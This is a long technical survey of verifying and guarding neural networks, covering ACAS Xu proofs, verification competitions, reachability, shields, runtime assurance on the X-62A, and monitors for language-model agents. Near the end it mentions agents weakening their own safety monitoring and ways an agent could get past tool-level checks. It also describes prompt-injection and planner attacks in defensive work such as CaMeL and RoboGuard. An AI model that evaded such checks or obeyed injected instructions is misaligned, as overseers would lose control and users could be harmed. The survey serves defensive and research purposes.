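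A better search algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which no known algorithm is always fast. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast on these networks could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

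### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues wanted to check a more realistic system, and chose an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The system had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

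Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers. It received five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scored five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the one with the lowest score was chosen. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a finite number of tests cannot cover every input in a continuous range.

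Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to take values that don't match the ReLU function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to determine the signs of all the rest.

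| Property | Networks | Result | Time for finished checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 4.6 days |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
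| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | unfinished | |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

These properties are much easier to state than properties about pedestrians, because the inputs already have names such as "distance" and "speed". The counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

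Writing the right property was still hard. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruding aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tended to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away.

### The yearly competition

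Since 2020, verifiers have competed each year on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2025 competition included the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds for each. According to Kaulen and colleagues, three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Part of the gain came from faster hardware, but the algorithms have also improved greatly.

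The strongest tool is α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that it won VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 and was developed in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

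The 94% depends heavily on which problems the organisers include. A deliberately simple entry that searched for counterexamples and calculated bounds, but never split a problem, solved 1,551. By contrast, when one benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers, it failed to finish 5% of them, and 14% of those for the hardest network.

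Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. The same tool solved only 125 of 200 problems about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply their internal signals together, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. The designers of the transformer problems had also removed the easiest ones.

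The largest openly published language models have a trillion parameters or more, which is over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 13 million times as many as those vision transformers. The competition's closest benchmark to language has two small classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence, but doesn't check the language model that produced them. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

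### Can the verifiers be trusted?

Verification tools can have bugs of their own, and the competition has exposed errors in their results. One benchmark in 2025 consisted entirely of problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was probably the result of a bug. The published results list 12 such proofs by one tool and 18 by another. On a different benchmark with 100 problems, one tool reported 97 proofs while three others each reported five counterexamples, so the tools must have disagreed on at least two problems.

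Rounding remains a problem because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of nearly every operation. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards did not guarantee correct results. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules are stricter about what counts as a counterexample, although Ladner and colleagues say borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

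In the longer term, the organisers aim to make verifiers write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. As with safety kernels, engineers would then have to trust only a small component, in this case the checker. This alone would not solve the rounding problem, because a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network that runs on the aircraft.

### What a robustness proof covers

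Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if no change to that input smaller than some limit alters the network's output. Engineers like this property because they can specify it without defining a pedestrian or a cat. They take one picture, allow each pixel to change slightly, and use the verifier to check whether the label can change.

Proofs about neural networks usually cover only small changes to the input. In one benchmark, an indoor robot's camera shifts by only distances such as 0.01 millimetres or turns by only angles such as 0.00025 degrees. The best tools settled at least 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems in 2025, but a robot driving across a room leaves the proven region almost immediately.

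Each proof also applies to one starting input, so engineers can't infer from it what would happen at another. Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At three of them, changes of up to 0.1 in the inputs never altered the advice, while at the other two a change of 0.05 could.

Researchers measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the label. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible, on the task of sorting small images into ten categories.

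| Permitted change to each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Training for robustness against larger changes made the network much worse at the task itself. The certified figures are also averages over test images. They do not measure how the network handles fog, an unusual viewpoint or a kind of object missing from the training data.

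A network could give a correct answer at every moment and still behave unsafely, because safety depends on how a series of answers affects the world. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that followed the ACAS Xu networks' advice would avoid a collision.

### Putting the network in a loop

To answer such a question, a verifier needs a model of the physics as well as the network. It starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and bounds the commands the network could give anywhere in that set. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set, called a reachable set, containing every state the system could be in when the network next acts, and repeats the process. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the time covered.

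*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Each tool proved in less than four seconds that the gap between the cars stays large enough for five seconds.

Another problem uses a relative of ACAS Xu that advises a pilot to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is already descending. For ten seconds, it must not come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. The pilot can often follow the advice with any of three accelerations, so there are up to 59,049 sequences of choices. Some tools could not handle all of these efficiently, so the organisers allowed a simpler version in which the pilot always picks the middle option or always picks the worst one.

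| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot picks the middle option | Pilot picks the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally at this point, so a violation is not yet a collision. But the result shows that checking the advice alone is not enough, because whether the same networks keep the required separation depends on how fast the aircraft was descending and how firmly the pilot responds.

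### How errors grow

Errors in reachable sets build up because each computed set is slightly too large and the next calculation starts from it. Suppose a controller is meant to bring a quantity *x* to zero. It outputs *u* = −0.5*x*, and the new value is *x* + *u*. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, the real system halves it at each step, and after ten steps it lies within about 0.001 of zero.

A crude verifier bounds the controller and the physics separately. It finds that *u* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, adds this to the range of *x*, and concludes that the new value lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation ignores the fact that *u* always pushes against *x*, the same kind of error as in the interval arithmetic for the two units. After ten steps, the computed range extends almost 58 in each direction, so the verifier can't prove that the system is safe, even though it is stable.

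Real tools avoid the worst of this by tracking how the command depends on the state, or by splitting the starting set into many pieces. For a drone that had to reach a certain height and stay there, one tool needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. Another took 33 seconds without splitting, and a third succeeded only after shrinking the range of each starting position and speed to a hundredth of its size.

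None of the tools could fully solve a spacecraft-docking problem, although it lasts only 40 steps. The spacecraft seems to behave well in simulations, but in one tool's calculation the reachable set "explodes over time", and another tool could prove safety only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the problem's unusual safety rule, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target. The controller has two layers of 256 units, which is tiny by modern standards, and no controller in the comparison had more than about a thousand units.

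Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a robot that had to drive around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Neural certificates

A reachable set covers a limited time. To prove that a system stays safe forever, engineers can use a certificate, a function that marks out a set of states the system can never leave. For the robot approaching a ledge, the recoverable region played this role, and its boundary was a simple formula. When nobody can find such a formula, researchers can train a second network to supply one. The verifier then checks two conditions:

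- Every state that the certificate accepts is safe.
- From every state that the certificate accepts, the controller's next action leads to another state that it accepts.

If both conditions hold and the system starts in an accepted state, it stays safe after any number of steps. The same kind of induction proved the camera-cover kernel correct. It reduces a question about endless sequences of steps to a question about a single step. Researchers combine the controller, the model of the physics and the certificate into one large network, which an ordinary verifier can check.

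The certificate doesn't have to come from a trustworthy source, because a bad one fails the check. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of the competition's problems of this kind, half of them with counterexamples. However, the systems had only two to six state variables, and the verifier has to cover every combination of their values, not just small regions around known examples.

The certificate also depends on the physical model. In another benchmark, on drone stability, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The tool proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest, but these results strictly apply only to the approximation. A certificate based on the wrong physics can fail even when the proof is correct, as the Simplex module can on a wet floor.

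### Extracting a simpler policy

Engineers can also replace the network with something easier to verify. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced the VIPER algorithm for this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). VIPER trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action, to imitate a trained network.

Training a decision tree only on the network's recorded actions doesn't work well, because the tree's small mistakes lead it into situations that aren't in the recordings. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the action the network would take in each situation the tree reaches, adds these examples to the training data and trains a new tree. It gives extra weight to situations in which a wrong action would have worse consequences.

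A tree is easy to verify because each path through it covers a simple range of inputs. Suppose the robot near the ledge brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and a tree for speeds up to 2 metres per second has two rules:

- At up to 1 metre per second, brake if the ledge is within 0.5 metres.
- At higher speeds, brake if the ledge is within 2 metres.

The stopping distance is *v*²/2, which is at most 0.5 metres in the first case and 2 metres in the second, so both rules are safe if the robot reacts instantly. But at 1.1 metres per second, the robot brakes 2 metres away when it needs only about 0.6 metres to stop. A network could follow the stopping-distance curve more closely. So could a larger tree, but it would have more cases to check.

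In VIPER's three experiments, the tree did as well as the network. One tree provably never lost a toy version of the video game Pong, and another provably kept a pole balanced on a moving cart. These tasks were small, though, and the trees received quantities such as the ball's position rather than screen pixels, so their input was the kind that symbolic agents had always had.

Other extracted policies have lost some performance. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues produced short, readable programs that drove a simulated racing car. The programs drove more smoothly than the neural networks and coped better with unfamiliar tracks, but had slower lap times. In either case, the proof covers only the tree or program, so engineers who keep using the original network because it performs better lose the guarantee.

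### Proofs about small transformers

Extraction seems least promising for language models, which are useful because they handle tasks that nobody could fit into a short program. Some researchers have instead tried to shorten proofs about a transformer by using an understanding of how it works internally. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, studied 151 very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers.

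The obvious way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. If the input is four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, for example that it attends more to larger numbers. The proof then bounds how far the weights depart from this pattern and derives a minimum accuracy for all inputs at once.

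Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but a more faithful account of the model's mechanism raised the guaranteed accuracy. Interpretability researchers can therefore use these proofs as a strict test of their explanations, because an explanation that leaves out something important produces a weak bound.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights, small irregularities that fitted no explanation. Unless a proof handles these one by one, it must allow for the worst way they could combine. In the real network they mostly cancelled out, but in the proof they accumulated from one operation to the next, much as errors accumulate in a reachable set. These transformers had a single layer and an exactly defined task, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers, and for most of what people ask of it, nobody can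 write down the condition its output should satisfy.

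## Runtime checks around learned systems

Engineers can check each command a neural network issues even when nobody can prove much about its weights. Runtime checking needed less change than any of the other older methods. The proof about the camera-cover kernel assumed nothing about the planner, so it still holds if a neural network sends the commands. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends confining learned components to the jobs that suit them and using the rest of the architecture to keep their failures from spreading.

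Rushby's two conditions still apply, though they are often hard to meet with learned systems. The property must concern only things that the checker controls, and nothing outside the checker may be able to make it false.

### Computing a shield

Engineers wrote the early kernels' rules by hand, but a shield is a runtime filter that a program computes from a specification and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) explain the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and nobody knows exactly how its energy use depends on the water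 level, so the agent has to learn to save energy by trial and error without breaking the rules for the water level and the valve.

The program builds the shield in five steps:

1. It translates the specification into a safety automaton, a state machine that follows events and enters an error state as soon as they violate the specification. Here, the automaton keeps track of how long the valve has held its setting.
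2. It takes an abstraction of the environment, which engineers have to supply. This is another state machine, listing what the water can do. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The heater does not appear because it can't make the tank overflow.
3. It combines the two machines into a game. Each second, an imaginary opponent picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and the agent then picks a valve setting. The agent loses if the game reaches the error state.
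4. It finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the opponent does.
5. In each state, it allows exactly those actions that are sure to keep the game in the winning region.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the tank's level is always a whole number of litres. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program can find the winning region by working backwards from the error. If the level is 98 and the valve must stay open for one more second, the tank may reach 100 and the agent cannot prevent it, so that state is lost. A level of 96 with two seconds to go is also lost, because it can lead to 98 with one second to go.

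| Seconds the valve must keep its setting | Lost levels if open | Lost levels if closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 and above | 1 |
| 2 | 96 and above | 2 and below |
| 3 | 94 and above | 3 and below |

Each new valve setting lasts at least three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres and closing it when the level is below 4 litres. A monitor that only compared the level with 100 litres would react too late. The winning region serves the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex, but a program finds the winning region by searching a game, while an engineer derives the recoverable region from physics.

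Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the shield has to stay on after training because the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself.

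The shield's guarantee for the tank holds only if the abstraction is accurate, because the shield controls the valve, and only the abstraction connects the valve to the water level. If 3 litres a second could flow in, the shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102. The game counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. A second pipe into the tank would break the other condition, because water could then arrive without passing through the valve.

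Building the abstraction is now easier for some simulated tasks. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the model of a small grid world automatically, computes the shield and blocks forbidden actions during training. Larger tasks are still a problem because the usual computation grows too quickly with the size of the task. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) therefore splits a task into parts and computes their shields in parallel.

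### What a shield costs

A shield that guards against every possible outcome may forbid almost everything in an environment where a serious accident is always possible but very unlikely. A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action is that safe, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The shield starts with a list of possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent explores.

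In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. In the "gravity" task, it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in.

| Task | Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | estimated probabilities | 5.12 | 0% |
| Gravity | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
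| Gravity | estimated probabilities | 8.27 | 4.0% |

In the gravity task, the agent earned about a third less reward with a shield that used the true probabilities than with no shield. When the shield had to estimate the probabilities, the agent earned less than half of that reduced amount. The first loss is acceptable because the unshielded agent crashes in 99% of its episodes. The further loss occurs because the shield blocks safe actions for which it has little data.

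A shield can fail if it doesn't look far enough ahead. Both roads in the crossroads task take 100 steps. When the shield looked only 75 steps ahead, the agent took the dangerous road and ended up in an unsafe state as often as with no shield.

A shield's caution can also keep an agent from finding better behavior. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent first found an imperfect route. The shield had plenty of data about that route and little about the others, so it rated the familiar route safer and kept the agent on it. To reduce this problem, Brorholt and colleagues gave up the guarantee during training and let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps, picking at random from all actions instead.

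### When the model is wrong

Estimated probabilities may also understate the danger. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of building a shield from data. One used the best estimate of each probability. The other calculated a range for each probability, with 95% confidence that every range contained the true value, and assumed the worst values within those ranges. They built the shields from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, shields based on best estimates often missed the required level of safety. The worst-case shields met it but earned less reward until they had more data, and with very few samples the method sometimes could not produce a shield.

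More data of this kind does not help if the engineers have wrongly assumed that something cannot happen. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) give an example with a simulated mine pump in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The shield's model was built on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. A shield that enforced both rules achieved full compliance in training. When the researchers let the two conditions coincide, the rules contradicted each other and compliance fell to zero.

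Their own system watches for events that break its assumptions. When it detects one, it pauses the agent, rewrites the specification with a program that learns logical rules from examples, and computes a new shield. For the mine, it restricted the pumping rule to times when there was no methane. Compliance returned to 100%, and the average reward was −765, compared with −747 for the fixed shield and −672 for an agent with no shield.

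The 100% measures compliance only with the rewritten rules. The program resolved the contradiction by letting the water rise rather than risk an explosion. Most engineers would probably agree with that choice of which danger to accept, but on Earth Observing-1 people made such choices. Georgescu and colleagues point out that people can read the changes their program makes to the rules. They also had to add an assumption that the methane keeps clearing for long enough to pump, because otherwise no shield could guarantee that the water would ever go down.

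### Learned controllers on a test aircraft

A game that modeled a fighter jet with a list of discrete states would be far too large, so engineers rely on runtime assurance. The best-known example is the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA used learned controllers to fly it.

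They kept the aircraft's existing protection, which dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

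The learned controllers changed constantly while the safety trips stayed the same. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which included the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a crewed one. Gray said every flight still counted as low-risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. A verification method that had to analyse the controller would have struggled to keep up with so many changes.

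The flights' safety can't be credited to the trips alone, because safety pilots could take over at any time, although FlightGlobal reported that they did not need to intervene in the dogfights. DARPA said the first flights had differed somewhat from the simulations. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a flight test of another neural-network controller, lists further precautions. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test area, a minimum altitude keeps it away from the ground, and the team also tests the runtime assurance with a scripted controller.

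A trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance if the controller is supposed to fly close to the limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system called Guardrails, which blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

- command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command
- λ = e^(−β *h*) when *h* is positive, and 1 otherwise

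The backup is a level 180-degree turn. Guardrails repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began this turn immediately, and *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the turn. The number β sets how abruptly the backup takes over. With β = 1, the backup has 5% of the control at *h* = 3, 37% at *h* = 1 and all of it at *h* = 0.

In September 2024, Guardrails passed all 14 of its tests on the X-62A in five flights. The tests covered limits on altitude, position and the load on the pilot. In one, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more than the permitted 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g. The proof uses a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, and in that model the load can't overshoot the command. Rushby's condition about controlled variables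 was not quite met, because Guardrails controls the command rather than the load to which the limit applies.

The pilot in these tests was human, which should make little difference for a filter of this type. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar filter that kept a reinforcement-learned controller safe in an X-62A simulation. A network may still push against the limits in ways that no pilot would. The flights have moved on to harder tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed training jet over eight flights in 2026. The Air Force Test Center has also tested stronger rules to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits.

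### Learned controllers in space

Space researchers first combined learned controllers with runtime checks in ground tests. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to inspect a spacecraft, used a runtime filter to enforce limits on position and velocity, and tested the system on drones.

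Controllers trained by reinforcement learning reached orbit in 2025. On 27 May, the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped, fan-propelled robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The researchers had trained the controller in simulation with varied targets and mass distributions, and tested it on the ground. On 30 October, a team from the University of Würzburg used a controller trained in simulation to turn a small satellite, InnoCube, to a chosen orientation during a single pass of about nine minutes.

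These tasks were narrow, which limited the possible harm. A small robot driven by fans can't hit anything very hard, and a satellite that turns the wrong way for a few minutes usually has time to recover. Such tasks are a sensible place to start, but they don't show that a filter would contain a learned controller operating a rocket engine.

On Astrobee, Stanford researchers used a learned model only to suggest a starting point for a conventional route-planning program, which still enforced the safety constraints. This made planning 50 to 60% faster. A bad suggestion would mainly waste time, because the learned model could not send commands by itself.

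Monitors have also proved useful on robots not designed with verification in mind. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place. Runtime monitors caught the faults researchers deliberately introduced. They also exposed requirements that the robot had seemed to meet in simulation but could not reliably meet on physical hardware.

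### Language models as planners

A language model can write a plan as text, which other software can check before the system acts on it. The Remote Agent had removed the sequence of commands that people and programs could review before the spacecraft received it, and a written plan makes such review possible again.

NASA took advantage of this on Mars. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. According to NASA's January 2026 account, the models used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a path with waypoints. Human planners normally do this work. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

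Anthropic says the engineers also reviewed the routes and made small changes. At one narrow passage, ground-level images showed the sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images Claude had used, so the engineers split that part of the route into smaller segments. The simulator alone might have missed the ripples if its map lacked the same detail. Every command had to pass through the ground team, so none could bypass the check. But no check on Earth can control whether a wheel sinks into the Martian sand.

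Checks that take hours suit a rover that gets its instructions once a day. A robot in a building needs an automatic one. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built such a guard, RoboGuard, and describe it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). It starts from general rules in English and the robot's map of its surroundings. A separate language model, which never receives the user's request, turns these into temporal logic. For example, the rule might be that the robot must not block emergency exits. If the map shows that door 3 is an emergency exit, the model could write:

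- □ ¬(parked at door 3)

A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with the formulas and changes the plan if it violates them. The researchers attacked the robot with prompts designed to make its planner misbehave. The robot carried out 92% of the unsafe plans without the guard and less than 2.5% with it. The guard did not reduce the robot's performance on safe plans.

The comparison between plan and formula is exact, but a language model wrote the formula. If the model overlooks door 3, or if the map does not mark the door as an exit, the robot can park there without violating the formula. Keeping the user's request away from this model protects it against manipulation, but does not prevent ordinary mistakes.

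### Rules for software agents

Language-model agents that work on computers act through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send email" or "delete file". Each call has a name, a time and a list of arguments. A monitor therefore receives discrete, labelled events, as it did with symbolic agents, instead of the pixels and continuous signals of other learned systems.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun use these events in *AgentSpec* (2025), a small language for writing rules about agents. A rule specifies the event that triggers it, a condition to test, and what to do if the condition holds. For instance, whenever the agent is about to delete a file, a rule could check whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, ask the user. Other rules can stop the agent or substitute a different action. The checks take milliseconds.

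| Type of agent | Result with hand-written rules | Result with rules written by OpenAI's o1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that write and run code | prevented over 90% of unsafe runs | identified 87% of risky code |
| Simulated household robots | prevented all hazardous actions | caught 71% of hazards; 96% of alarms were correct |
| Simulated self-driving cars | obeyed all the traffic laws tested | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

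The share of alarms that are correct, 96% in the tests, depends on how common hazards are. If half of the test cases were hazardous, the rules must have raised false alarms on about 3% of the harmless ones. If only one action in 1,000 were hazardous in everyday use, the same rules would raise about 33 false alarms for every 1,000 actions and still miss the real hazard nearly a third of the time. Users who face so many false alarms will be tempted to relax the rules, as on Earth Observing-1.

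The rules also react only when an agent is about to do something forbidden, which may be too late. Wang and colleagues' later system, *Pro2Guard* (2025), records an agent's past runs, models how likely each situation is to follow another, and uses probabilistic model checking to estimate the risk ahead. It intervenes when the risk passes a threshold. With low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of the unsafe household tasks. With a milder setting that asked the agent to reconsider, the agent completed up to 80.4% of its tasks. The estimates come from past behaviour, so they may not hold for a new model or a new kind of task.

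The name of a tool call often reveals little about whether the call is harmful. An agent uses the same "send email" call to send a lunch invitation or a customer's bank details. "Run program" reveals even less, because an agent can write a program that deletes files without calling the "delete file" tool. A household robot chooses from a short list of actions, which probably helps explain why hand-written rules stopped every hazard there but not in code.

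Rushby's conditions suggest putting the check where the agent cannot bypass it. A rule on the "delete file" tool controls only that tool, and the agent could write a program that deletes files without it. If the operating system blocks the agent's programs from accessing anything outside one folder, the check covers every route to the files outside that folder. The agent must also be unable to change the check. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

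When information leaves the computer, a checker can track the data itself instead of relying on the name of the call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which derives a plan from the user's request alone and labels each piece of data with its source and who is allowed to read it. If a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices, the instruction can't alter the plan, and a rule can block sending an invoice to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. An agent with CaMeL completed 77% of a set of office tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The labels don't record whether the data is correct, so an agent can still send a customer the wrong price.

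## Proofs written by AI and proposals to prove whole systems safe

Runtime checks appeal to engineers partly because they require no proof about the system they guard. Such proofs used to take experts a long time. Modelling part of the Remote Agent's executive took 12 person-weeks in 1997, and verifying a complete program took far longer. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British research agency ARIA, experts spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, and six person-years verifying a compiler called CompCert.

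AI has made proofs much easier to produce. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems, and researchers were using these systems to verify working software. The job suits an untrusted AI because a small program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Someone still needs to read the statement being proved, but nobody needs to read the proof or know how the AI found it.

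### Proving that a program is correct

Take a program that returns the largest number in a list. It stores the first number, goes through the rest one at a time, and replaces the stored number whenever it meets a larger one. Its specification is a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the program finishes:

- result ∈ list ∧ ∀*x* ∈ list: *x* ≤ result

In words, the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. A model checker such as SPIN would need a limit on the list's length, but a proof can cover lists of any length by using a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. The invariant is that after the program has read *k* numbers, the stored number is the largest of them. This is true after the first number and each step keeps it true, so it holds at the end of the list.

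Finding the right invariant is often the hard part of a proof. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) analysed successful proofs by an AI agent and found that the largest 10% of the theorems accounted for almost half of the proof steps. Most of these theorems concerned loops, recursion and invariants.

The benchmark consists of 159 programs with hand-written specifications. A tool translates each program from Rust, an ordinary programming language, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agent then has up to 100 tool calls to prove that the program meets its specification.

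| Model | All 159 programs | 93 smaller programs | 66 larger programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% | 89.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.9% | 25.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 0% |

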